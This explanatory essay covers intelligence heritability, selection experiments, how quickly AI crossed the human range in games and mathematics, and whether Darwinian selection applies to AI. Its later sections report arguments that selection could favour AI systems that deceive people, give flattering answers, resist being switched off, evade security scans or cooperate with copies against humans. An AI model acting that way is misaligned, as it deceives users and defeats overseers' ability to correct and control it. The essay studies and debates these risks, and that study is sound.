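Many differences in ability aren't genetic. Average IQ scores rose by about three points per decade in many countries during the twentieth century, much faster than genes could change. In 1999, Michel Duyme and colleagues studied French children who had been neglected or abused and were adopted between the ages of four and six, with IQs below 86. By adolescence, their average gain ranged from about 8 points in poorer adoptive homes to about 19 in richer ones.

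Genes and environment can also combine in ways that a single heritability figure does not show. In 1958, Roderick Cooper and John Zubek took rats from two lines, one bred to do well in mazes and the other to do badly, and raised them in three kinds of cage.

| Cage | Average errors, "bright" line | Average errors, "dull" line |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 170 | 170 |
| Ordinary | 117 | 164 |
| With ramps, tunnels and other objects | 111 | 120 |

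The genetic difference mattered a lot in ordinary cages but very little in the others. An experimenter who used only ordinary cages would have found high heritability, even though richer cages nearly eliminated the dull line's disadvantage.

### How much human brains vary

Researchers can't calculate how much intelligence varies relative to its average, because IQ has no true zero. A person with an IQ of 150 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 75. Brain volume does have a true zero, so Miller and Penke (2007), in *The evolution of human intelligence and the coefficient of additive genetic variance*, used it instead. They measured genetic variability as:

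CV_A = 100 × (standard deviation / mean) × √h²

Brain scans gave an estimated mean brain volume of 1,261 cc, with a standard deviation of 104 cc and a heritability (h²) of 0.89. The additive genetic coefficient of variation (CV_A) is therefore about 7.8%, which means that a typical genetic difference from the average is about 8% of mean brain volume.

That is low for an organ, since the same measure is about 10 for lung volume, 25 for the thyroid gland and 27 for the volume of the heart's main pumping chamber. Miller and Penke infer that selection has long worked against unusually large or small brains, perhaps because large heads made birth dangerous. They find this hard to reconcile with theories in which selection favoured ever larger brains. Their comparison is rough because researchers measured the organs in different countries and with different methods.

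Brain volume is also a poor guide to intelligence among individuals. Miller and Penke averaged 15 small studies and found a correlation of 0.42 between the two. But in 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined results from more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of only 0.24, along with signs that researchers had been more likely to publish high correlations. In 2019, Gideon Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 in over 13,000 people from UK Biobank. Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates argued in 2017 that better intelligence tests give somewhat higher figures, of around 0.3 to 0.4.

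Brain volume has a correlation of 0.24 with test scores, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation in them. A person whose brain is 104 cc larger than average has an expected IQ of only 103.6. Most differences in intelligence have other causes, so the limited variation in brain volume doesn't show that intelligence varies little.

### How heritable test scores are

Estimates of the heritability of cognitive ability depend a great deal on the method.

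| Method | Estimated heritability |
|---|---|
| Twins in infancy | About 0.2 |
| Twins and siblings in adulthood | About 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Relatives of various degrees, UK Biobank | 0.41 |
| Whole genomes of unrelated people, UK Biobank | 0.33 |
| Common variants, UK Biobank | 0.16 to 0.23 |
| Common variants within families | About 0.2 |

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share nearly all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.75 and fraternal twins' at 0.45, the simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference, or 0.6. This assumes that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that affect their scores. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, a 2026 study of British children, notes that twin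 estimates rise from about 0.2 in infancy to about 0.6 in adulthood. One likely reason is that older children and adults choose more of their own surroundings. A child who finds reading easy may read more and so get better at it.

Genome studies test whether unrelated people with slightly more similar DNA also have more similar scores. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with the whole genomes of 347,630 people. It estimated a heritability of 0.33 for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The estimate from relatives in the same database was 0.41, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

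People with similar DNA also tend to live in the same places, which can make the effects of a place look genetic. In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* (2025), the statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev reports that Wainschtein's team's heritability estimates for education and fluid intelligence fell from 48% to 61% before correction to 32% to 34% after the team adjusted for ancestry and birthplace. Its estimate for height hardly changed. Nobody knows whether the correction was too small or too large.

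Studies within families compare the DNA each child inherited with what the child could have inherited from the same parents. Chance decides which half of each parent's DNA a child gets, so differences between neighbourhoods or social classes don't bias the comparison. Their heritability estimates for cognitive test scores are about 0.2, but they include only common variants and come from much smaller samples.

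Both sides of the debate claimed the whole-genome study as a victory, the blogger Scott Alexander observed in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* (2025). One side could point out that, on average across 34 traits, DNA accounts for about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives. Gusev replies that those estimates are too high because relatives also share environments, and that twin studies exaggerate heritability about twofold. *Is missing heritability actually missing?* adds that rare variants could account for at most about a quarter of heritability, too little to close the gap for IQ. That figure comes from a model of mutation and selection, and would be higher if selection were stronger than the model assumes.

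Part of the gap comes from the test. UK Biobank's fluid intelligence test has only 13 or 14 questions, and van den Berg and colleagues report that people's scores on two occasions correlate at only about 0.6. If the other 40% of the variation is random error, dividing by 0.6 gives the heritability of the stable part, which raises the whole-genome estimate from 0.33 to 0.55 and the within-family estimate from 0.2 to 0.33. Full IQ tests, which many twin studies use, are much more reliable. The heritability of a well-measured adult score in these populations is therefore probably between 0.3 and 0.6, which is lower than many twin studies suggest but still substantial.

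### The breeder's equation

Heritability determines how quickly selection can change a population. Breeders of plants and animals use a short equation to predict the result:

R = h²S

S is the chosen parents' average minus the whole population's average. R is the offspring's average minus that same population average. Here h² includes only genetic effects that add together, because parents pass these on most reliably.

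Suppose a population of rats averages 100 on a learning test, with a standard deviation of 15. A breeder mates only the top 20%, whose average is 121, so the selection differential (S) is 21. If heritability (h²) is 0.3, the response to selection (R) is 0.3 × 21 = 6.3, and the next generation should average 106.3. The offspring fall well short of their parents because much of the parents' advantage came from luck and their surroundings. After ten generations at this rate, the average rat would score 163. In the original population, only about one rat in 75,000 would have scored that high.

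The equation predicts one generation at a time, and real populations can stop responding to selection. The psychologist Robert Tryon bred rats for how few errors they made in a maze. By the seventh generation, his "bright" and "dull" lines hardly overlapped, but further selection made little difference. In 1949, Lloyd Searle found that the bright rats were not consistently better in other mazes. Tryon had bred rats that were better at his maze rather than more intelligent in general. The guppies that researchers bred for larger brains also learned only some tasks better.

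### A century of selecting maize

Other traits have kept changing for much longer. In 1896, Cyril Hopkins of the University of Illinois measured the oil in 163 ears of maize and began breeding from those with the most. The ears averaged about 4.7% oil, and the highest had about 6%. His successors continued the experiment, and after about 100 generations the average was around 20%, more than three times the highest value in the original ears. A line they bred for low oil fell close to zero, the lowest level possible.

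Selection can take a population far beyond its original range because the original population had only a small sample of the possible combinations of genes. If a trait depends on 100 genes, each with a helpful and an unhelpful version that are equally common, the average individual has 100 helpful copies out of a possible 200, because everyone has two copies of each gene. The standard deviation is about 7, so even among eight billion individuals, the highest would have only about 145. An individual with all 200 would be 14 standard deviations above average, and the chance of one arising without selection is 1 in 2²⁰⁰, a number with 61 digits.

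Selection makes such combinations much more likely by making each helpful version more common, and recombination brings together helpful versions from different ancestors. This works as long as each version helps by itself, unlike the parts of a complex adaptation, which are useless alone. In 2004, Cathy Laurie and colleagues found about 50 regions of DNA that affected oil content in the maize, mostly with small effects that added together. New mutations may also have contributed over so many generations.

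Animals have responded in similar ways. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised a strain of chicken from 1957 and one from 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 strain averaged 0.9 kg and the 2005 strain 4.2 kg. But fast growth makes modern meat chickens prone to leg and heart problems. High-oil maize similarly has a drawback, as it yields less grain.

A trait can change greatly without obvious harm to the organism. For 100 generations, Kenneth Weber selected the fruit flies that could fly furthest against the air in a wind tunnel. Their average flight speed rose from about 2 to 170 cm per second. When the selected flies competed with ordinary ones, he found little or no loss of fitness.

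These experiments show that a trait can exceed the highest value found in a population today. Cognitive test scores also depend on many genetic variants with small effects, so the same is probably true of human intelligence. How far this applies is unknown, because the effects may stop adding together in extreme combinations and no experiment has selected for general intelligence for anywhere near 100 generations.

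### Recent selection in humans

DNA from ancient skeletons now lets researchers look for natural selection on human abilities. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026), Ali Akbari and colleagues studied DNA from 15,836 people from Europe and western Asia. They found hundreds of gene variants that kept becoming more or less common over the past 10,000 years in ways that migration could not explain. Combinations of variants that predict higher cognitive test scores today also became more common.

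*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* reports a similar trend in 3,244 people who lived in western Eurasia between about 18,800 and 150 years ago. Their average polygenic score for general cognition, which adds up the estimated effects of many genetic variants, rose over time. There was no such rise in a separate score for language-linked variants in DNA that had changed quickly in human ancestors.

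Polygenic scores are weak evidence of how intelligent ancient people were. Akbari and colleagues found changes of around one standard deviation in some of their scores. If a score correlates at 0.3 with IQ, a change of that size predicts a difference of only 4.5 IQ points. Researchers also developed the scores in modern industrial societies, where the variants may affect exam results through patience or health. Akbari and colleagues say it is unclear which traits selection favoured in the past. Brains probably shrank somewhat over the same period.

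Selection can also reverse. In 2017, Augustine Kong and colleagues found that Icelanders with more of the genetic variants associated with more education had fewer children, and that these variants were slightly less common in people born in 1990 than in those born in 1910. Current average cognitive ability may therefore reflect what helped people reproduce at different times more than any limit on the brain.

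### Limits on living brains

Energy is one limit, and there is very strong evidence that brains use a lot of it. But a slightly larger brain needs only a little more. An adult's brain uses about 20 watts, so one 10% larger would need about 2 more watts, or roughly 40 kilocalories a day, which is less than half a banana provides. That could matter in a famine, but it can't explain why well-fed people aren't more intelligent.

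Birth limits the size of a baby's head. Miller and Penke cite a study in Zaire in which 6.9% of first-time mothers needed an emergency caesarean because the baby's head was too large for the pelvis. They suggest that a similar share of births was fatal in prehistory. Researchers disagree about why women did not evolve wider hips. The traditional answer is that wide hips would make walking inefficient, but Anna Warrener and colleagues found no such effect in 2015. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed in 2012 that birth happens when the baby's growing need for energy reaches the most its mother can supply. A newborn's brain is only about a third of its adult size, so birth only weakly limits adult brain size and limits intelligence even less.

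Brains also take a long time to develop. In 2014, Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues found that the brain's energy use peaks at around age five, at about two-thirds of what the whole body uses at rest. Children's bodies grow most slowly at about the same age, which suggests that the brain's needs delay the rest of their growth. Mammals with larger brains also tend to develop more slowly. This is good evidence that a large brain takes time to build, but nobody has shown that a longer childhood would make people more intelligent.

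Finally, signals take longer to cross a larger brain. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres per second, and many are far slower. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster but take up more space. How these delays affect intelligence is uncertain. Elephants and some whales have brains several times as large as a human's, so slow signals do not prevent larger brains, though they may make some kinds of thinking slower.

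## How wide the human range of ability is and how fast AI crosses it

We can't tell from the shared design of human brains how far apart Einstein and the village idiot are in ability. We would need a scale on which the distance between two people has a definite meaning, and IQ, the most familiar scale, isn't one.

### Why IQ cannot measure the gap

An IQ score is a rank. Test designers count people's correct answers, put the people in order and convert the order into scores that average 100, with a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does better than about 98% of people of the same age gets 130, whether they got two or twenty more questions right than the average person. If everyone became twice as good at reasoning, the average would still be 100 once the designers had updated the test. We therefore can't use IQ to judge whether the gap between people who score 70 and 130 is large or small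 compared with the gap between a person and a chimpanzee.

The French psychologist Alfred Binet, who published the first intelligence scale with Théodore Simon in 1905, made a similar point. He wrote that the scale did not measure intelligence the way people measure length, but arranged different intelligences in a hierarchy. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, explains why ranking things is not enough to measure them. A metre added to ten metres is the same length as a metre added to a hundred, so lengths differ only in amount. Prisons can be ranked by security, but one may be more secure because it has higher walls and another because it has more guards, and no common unit measures both improvements. Binet seems to have thought that intelligence was like this. Most specialists in mental testing nevertheless treat their scores as measurements.

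### Abilities with natural units

Other abilities have natural units, such as seconds or metres. In 1935, David Wechsler, an American psychologist who later designed some of the most widely used IQ tests, compared people on about ninety physical and mental traits. For each trait, he divided the value for the 999th person in every 1,000 by the value for the 2nd. Stephenson's (1936) review of Wechsler's *The Range of Human Capacities* lists some of the ratios.

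| Trait | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Learning to substitute symbols | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ less than they usually believe. Stephenson accepted this for physical traits but not for mental ones. On an intelligence test for applicants to University College London, the corresponding scores were 50 and 400, a ratio of 8, and he thought a longer test would have produced a larger ratio. Ratios also depend on where the scale starts. A temperature of 37.4°C is 1.04 times 36°C, but in kelvins, which start at absolute zero, the two differ by less than 0.5%. The IQ ratio in the table has the same weakness.

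Differences in what people produce can be much larger. *The range of human intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, which studies the pace of AI progress, cites the physicist William Shockley's finding that the best researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students in the United States and Canada, a third of the entrants scored zero and one entrant scored 100. These people had all chosen to do research or enter a mathematics contest, so the gaps in the whole population are probably wider.

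In 1957, Shockley explained how small differences in ability can produce very large differences in output, which could reconcile his results with Wechsler's. Publishing a paper requires several abilities, such as finding a good problem, making progress on it and knowing when to stop. If output is proportional to the product of eight such abilities, someone who is 50% better at each will produce about 25 times as much (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6).

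Chess players have a scale on which a given difference always means the same thing. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should on average score

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives odds of about 10 to 1. From a beginner at 800 to a world champion at 2,800 is 2,000 points, or odds of 100,000 to 1. In points, the champion's lead is five times as large as a 400-point lead, but in odds it is 10,000 times as large.

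The same problem arises when we compare humans with other animals. In one experiment from the 1960s, monkeys needed about 1,470 trials to learn to pick the odd object out of a set, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human learners 138. The gap between monkeys and children is 710 trials, slightly more than the 622 between children and the best learners. As a ratio, however, the second gap is much larger, because monkeys needed about twice as many trials as the children, who needed more than five times as many as the best learners. Even with a natural unit such as trials, whether the human range looks wide depends on whether we use differences or ratios.

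### How long game programs took

AI Impacts is mainly interested in a different measure, how hard it is to build a machine with a given level of ability. By this measure, the human range in board games looks wide, because programs took decades to go from beating weak players to beating the champion. Chess programs needed about forty years to rise from a rating of 1,300, typical of a casual player, to 2,800. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. In checkers, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but none beat a player close to the world's best until the 1990s.

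How fast AI crosses the human range also depends on where we start counting. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander notes that in 1997 the best Go program needed a large head start to beat an 11-year-old. As late as September 2015, no program was known to have beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. Go programs took about two decades to improve this much, but the last part of the improvement looked sudden.

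Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, warned that games might be exceptions. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), she estimated that a chess program gains only 30 to 60 Elo points when its hardware doubles in power, whereas doubling the size of a human brain might add about 300. At 60 points per doubling, a program needs 25 doublings to gain 1,500 points, which would take 50 years if hardware doubles in power every two years. At 300 points per doubling, it would need only five doublings, or ten years. The figure for brains is very rough. It assumes a correlation of about 1/3 between brain size and intelligence, and using the lower estimate of 0.24 would reduce it to about 215 points.

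A commenter on Grace's post also objected that chess champions have trained for thousands of hours, so the distance between a beginner and a champion may mostly reflect practice. If so, programs took the forty years to match training as well as talent, and the range of general intelligence could still be narrow.

### The broken rocket car

*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace 2015) uses an analogy to explain why programs took so long to get from the level of the weakest players to that of the strongest, even if human brains are so similar. Suppose a yard is full of rocket cars, and one can barely move because its fuel tank is broken. A mechanic could make it as fast as the others in an afternoon. An inventor whose first home-made car is just as slow might need two centuries of engineering to reach that speed. The two slow cars perform equally well, but the broken one already contains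 nearly all the design work that a fast car needs.

Less able people may have the same brain design as a genius but more faults, including harmful mutations. Evolution would maintain such differences however hard it was to improve the design itself. The extreme case is a dead person, whose brain closely resembles a living one but has no ability. AI passed that level long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it would soon overtake living people.

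This argument undermines Yudkowsky's inference from similar brains to rapid progress. It also means that large differences between people are not evidence that progress will be slow. The times AI took to cross the human range in games are better evidence, because they come from machines that people have built.

Alexander accepted Grace's data but thought her explanation incomplete, because the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems far greater than the difference between that person and Einstein. He considered the possibility that people use very little of their brainpower when they play chess. A brain can guide a hand to catch a ball but struggles to multiply two-digit numbers, much as a powerful gaming computer would be slow at arithmetic if its owner could calculate only by building a calculator inside a game. But that idea doesn't explain why self-driving cars had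 also spent years better than the worst human drivers but worse than the best, since driving relies on vision and movement, which brains evolved to handle.

He also considered whether humans might be far beyond other animals. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50 and Einstein 200. An AI project that reached 20 after five years and continued at the same speed would reach 50 after twelve and a half years and 200 after fifty, so it would spend most of that time within the human range. Alexander found this hard to believe, but could not rule it out. He would also find it worrying, because if evolution produced such a large increase in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

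### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025, after someone on X called the village idiot and Einstein diagram completely wrong, Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". But he said AI had crossed it in less than 7% of its 75-year history, or about five years. He also said AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024, and that he had won the one clear bet his peers had offered on the question. This was apparently his bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had given AI a lower chance than Yudkowsky did of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Two AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

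The diagram has no units, so his concession started a dispute about what it meant. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky wrote that the distance between the two men is tiny "in the space of brain designs", which is not a measure of time or performance. Some readers think the main point was the vast space to the right of Einstein, and nothing in AI's recent history contradicts that. Others read the diagram as a forecast. In 2017, Alexander took it to mean that an AI could match an average person on one day and Einstein on the next. Yudkowsky confirmed in 2025 that he had been wrong about the time between the two levels, and said he had not been discussing the space above them.

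In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky also expected that AI would at some point take only weeks or hours to become far more capable than anything else. A former employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, remembered people there expecting AI to go from almost useless for intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. Defenders reply that these forecasts were about AI much more advanced than any that existed in 2025.

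Another defence is that language models are a special case. They learn first by imitating human writing, which quickly brings them near the level of ordinary writers. They improve more slowly after that because there is much less writing by geniuses to imitate. On this view, a different kind of AI could still cross the human range very quickly. Critics answer that measures such as the length of tasks AI can complete have risen fairly steadily, with no obvious slowdown near the human level.

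The diagram holds up well as a claim about design, because language models with very different abilities often have nearly the same architecture. It has so far failed as a forecast that AI would cross the human range within days or weeks.

### Mathematics since 2020

Some of the clearest results since the concession come from mathematics. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 got about three-quarters of four-digit additions wrong, which puts it near the bottom of the range for educated adults. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI, tests the top of the range. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. A few months later, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems (13%) in one run and eight over two runs, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according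 to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. But five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved were among the 20 that Epoch had kept secret. The problems are so specialised that most mathematicians could probably solve few of them, so even the model that scored 5% solved problems that most people can't. The rise from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months therefore covers only the top of the human range.

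AI then solved problems that no human had solved. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of $1 million. Another is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had found a new related result but could not resolve the hypothesis. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier.

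Three months later, on November 20, Anthropic's mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

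Claude worked with Alpöge, who guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what a leading mathematician can do with AI than of what AI can do without one. But mathematicians had worked on the problem for 167 years without success.

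| Field | Part of the human range | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Casual player to world champion | 40 years |
| Checkers | Good amateur to near-champion | 40 years |
| Go | Most of the range | 25 years |
| Backgammon | Most of the range | 20 years |
| Mathematics (language models) | Failing at four-digit addition to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis | 6 years |

AI took two to two and a half years to cross the human range in mathematics, counting from the models that Yudkowsky placed at the village idiot's level. That is about 3% of AI's history, much faster than in any of the board games but much slower than some people once expected. Alexander illustrated a sudden takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by February 1. Progress in mathematics may be unusually fast because computers can check many answers automatically,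 which gives AI systems plenty of reliable feedback during training.

### Why there is no single crossing date

AI systems have improved faster at some tasks than at others. Alongside the 97.6% score, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a genetics test. OpenAI gives no human scores for these two tests, so the low percentages do not prove that people would do better. Which of two AI systems is better can also depend on the test. Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by about ten percentage points on FrontierMath Tier 4 but trailed it by about eight on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects.

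The result can also depend on how researchers run a test. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, which requires AI to work out how to act in unfamiliar environments. OpenAI changed two settings and got 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, said Astra had "effectively" reached human parity, but someone who looked only at the standard score might disagree.

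Alexander suggested in 2017 that computers might spend so long in the human range because they are superhuman at some parts of a task and subhuman at others. Self-driving cars, for example, had faster reflexes than people but coped badly with ice. He was still surprised that the strengths and weaknesses so often averaged out to a level within the human range.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They argue that an average of these abilities has no objective meaning, because any way of combining them into one number is arbitrary. Suppose the average person scores 100 for both mathematics and running an office, and an AI scores 200 and 60. With equal weights, the AI averages 130 and is above the human level. If running an office counts four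 times as much, it averages 88 and is below. Both weightings are reasonable, so people could agree on everything the AI can do and still disagree about whether it has passed the human level.

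## Which evolutionary conclusions carry over to AI

Even an AI system clearly above human level would not necessarily do to people what people did to gorillas. A conclusion from biology carries over to AI only if its cause is present there too. For example, light hunting can wipe out gorillas because they breed slowly, but it hardly affects mice, which breed fast.

This test can remove a reason to expect an outcome, but it can't rule that outcome out, because something else might cause it. For instance, an AI system has no evolved survival instinct, but it might still protect itself to achieve some other goal.

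Several of the conclusions about animals depend on natural selection, so it matters whether AI systems undergo it.

### Whether AI systems evolve

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in how much each variant is copied. Training a single model doesn't meet these conditions. A developer starts with a network of random numbers, called weights, and adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the network's errors. There is only one network throughout, and it leaves no offspring, so training is more like an animal learning than a population evolving.

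Running the finished model doesn't meet the conditions either. A company may run thousands of copies at once, but they all have the same weights. Without variation, the covariance term in the Price equation is zero, however unequally customers use the copies.

All three conditions do hold across different models and their successors, since companies sell varied models, build new ones from old code and data, and drop those that customers don't like. By this standard, AI systems evolve in the same sense that cars do.

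*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tests whether a language model could evolve without a developer choosing its successors. A model that copies its own weights makes exact copies, which cannot evolve, so Hintze built small models that reproduce imperfectly. Each model writes out a "genome", a short program that trains a new model to write out the same program. The model picks each character with some randomness, and the resulting errors are the mutations.

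In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring genomes were exact copies, and every mutation broke the program. Hintze then added comments to the program, which the computer ignores. Harmless mutations appeared in the comments and later generations inherited them, so language models can in principle evolve.

AI models did not evolve very well when they copied and mutated their own weights. Hintze selected them for a simple block-catching task, in which the original models got half the trials right. After up to 5,000 generations, the models that could still reproduce averaged only 57% to 60%. Many populations died out as harmful mutations accumulated. In 12 of the 100 populations with the highest mutation rate, mutations had commented out the line of code that causes mutations, so the models made exact copies and stopped evolving. Natural selection also favours accurate copying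 in organisms, but no organism can lower its mutation rate to zero.

The obstacle for larger models is instead the computing time needed to train offspring. Hintze trained a new network using samples of output from Qwen3-0.6B, a small commercial model. After about two days on a powerful rented chip, the offspring's advantage over guessing on standard tests was only about a third of its parent's. Producing 100 better-trained offspring would take about four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card.

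These small experiments by one researcher suggest that a capable AI system is currently much easier to copy than to evolve, though cheaper computing would change the costs.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks doesn't need AI systems to reproduce by themselves, because he counts the choices of companies and customers as selection. His argument runs as follows:

1. Companies and states compete, so they hand more and more decisions to AI agents. Those that refuse fall behind.
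2. These agents meet Lewontin's three conditions, so natural selection acts on them.
3. Selection favours anything that helps an agent spread, including deceiving people, gaining resources and being hard to switch off.
4. The mechanisms that lead animals to help one another will not lead AI systems to help humans.
5. The most influential agents will therefore be selfish, and people will lose control of them as they become more capable.

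To support the third step, Hendrycks compares an AI system that is easy to switch off with one that a company has built into its daily operations. The second is more likely to survive, whether or not it wants to. Training can also favour deception, because people reward answers they believe are true. If a model has information they lack, the answer they expect may earn more reward than the correct one.

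The fourth step covers several kinds of cooperation. Animals often return favours, but humans would have little to offer a far more capable system. People rarely cooperate with ravens for the same reason. Animals also help their relatives, and the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours this:

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r measures how closely they are related. Full siblings have an r of 0.5, so selection favors giving up one offspring to help a sibling only if the sibling gains more than two. Hendrycks states this rule the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. Two exact copies of an AI system would have an r of 1, while a human and an AI system have an r of 0. Kinship could therefore lead AI systems to help one another, but not to help people. Competition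 between groups has a similar effect. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own community and attack others.

Hendrycks doesn't think this outcome is certain. He recommends designing AI systems' goals carefully, inspecting their internal workings, and creating institutions, including groups of AI systems that keep others in check, to restrain selfish agents.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. But they use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework to argue that a process can be more or less Darwinian. AI developers make large, deliberate changes, whereas mutations are mostly small and undirected. Companies also borrow from one another, so AI lineages don't form a neat family tree. The most important difference is that people choose which systems to copy.

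Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. Such breeding still meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but it doesn't have to produce selfishness. Dog breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding, and Belyaev's foxes became tame in much the same way. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions partway through his argument. He shows that AI meets a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, but then draws a conclusion that is reliable only for selection without a breeder.

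They also deny that competition between companies must make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

AI might be harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and because even its designers don't fully understand how it works. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders also knew nothing about genes for thousands of years. They accept that this sometimes went wrong, as when some new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. They also warn that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and armies could select AI systems for killing.

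Domestication is a good reply to the claim that competition will give AI systems an instinct for dominance. It is a weaker reply to the claim that selection favours deception, because a customer may never discover that a convincing answer was false, whereas everyone can see that an aircraft has crashed. Boudry and Friederich object that a system would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness. But a system can learn to give flattering answers without any selfish motive, because people prefer them.

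### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in PNAS that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They describe two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the goals and control which systems reproduce. In the ecosystem scenario, systems spread in an open environment without that control, and those that copy themselves best become more common.

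Experiments with simple programs show that an ecosystem scenario can produce parasites. In Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s, small programs competed for memory and processing time, and some became parasites that used other programs to copy themselves. In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) began a similar simulation with a program that copies other programs. Short parasites appeared almost immediately and spread because they took less time to copy. Exploitation doesn't require intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, can change its host's behaviour in ways that help it spread.

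Müller and colleagues also doubt that people could remain reliable breeders of AI systems. Farmers mostly selected animals for traits such as milk or wool, which didn't make them harder to control, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help a system deceive its developers or escape.

Imperfect control also selects for the ability to evade it, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Antibiotics have produced resistant bacteria in this way. Suppose one copy of a program in a million can partly evade a security scan. Each scan deletes 99.9% of ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, and the survivors then multiply. The ratio of evasive to ordinary copies rises 500-fold with each scan, so after three scans the evasive copies outnumber the others by 125 to 1. This happens only if the copies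 vary, because a scan that can detect one copy can detect all identical copies.

AI systems could also evolve faster than most organisms, by passing on what they had learned or by finding useful code and adding it to their own. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares adding code to the way bacteria can acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria instead of waiting for the right mutation. Müller and colleagues therefore want humans to have complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

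Boudry replied in May 2026 with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette, and a longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He agrees that AI systems reproducing in the wild would be dangerous but thinks current research is far from that point. Müller and colleagues had cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce.

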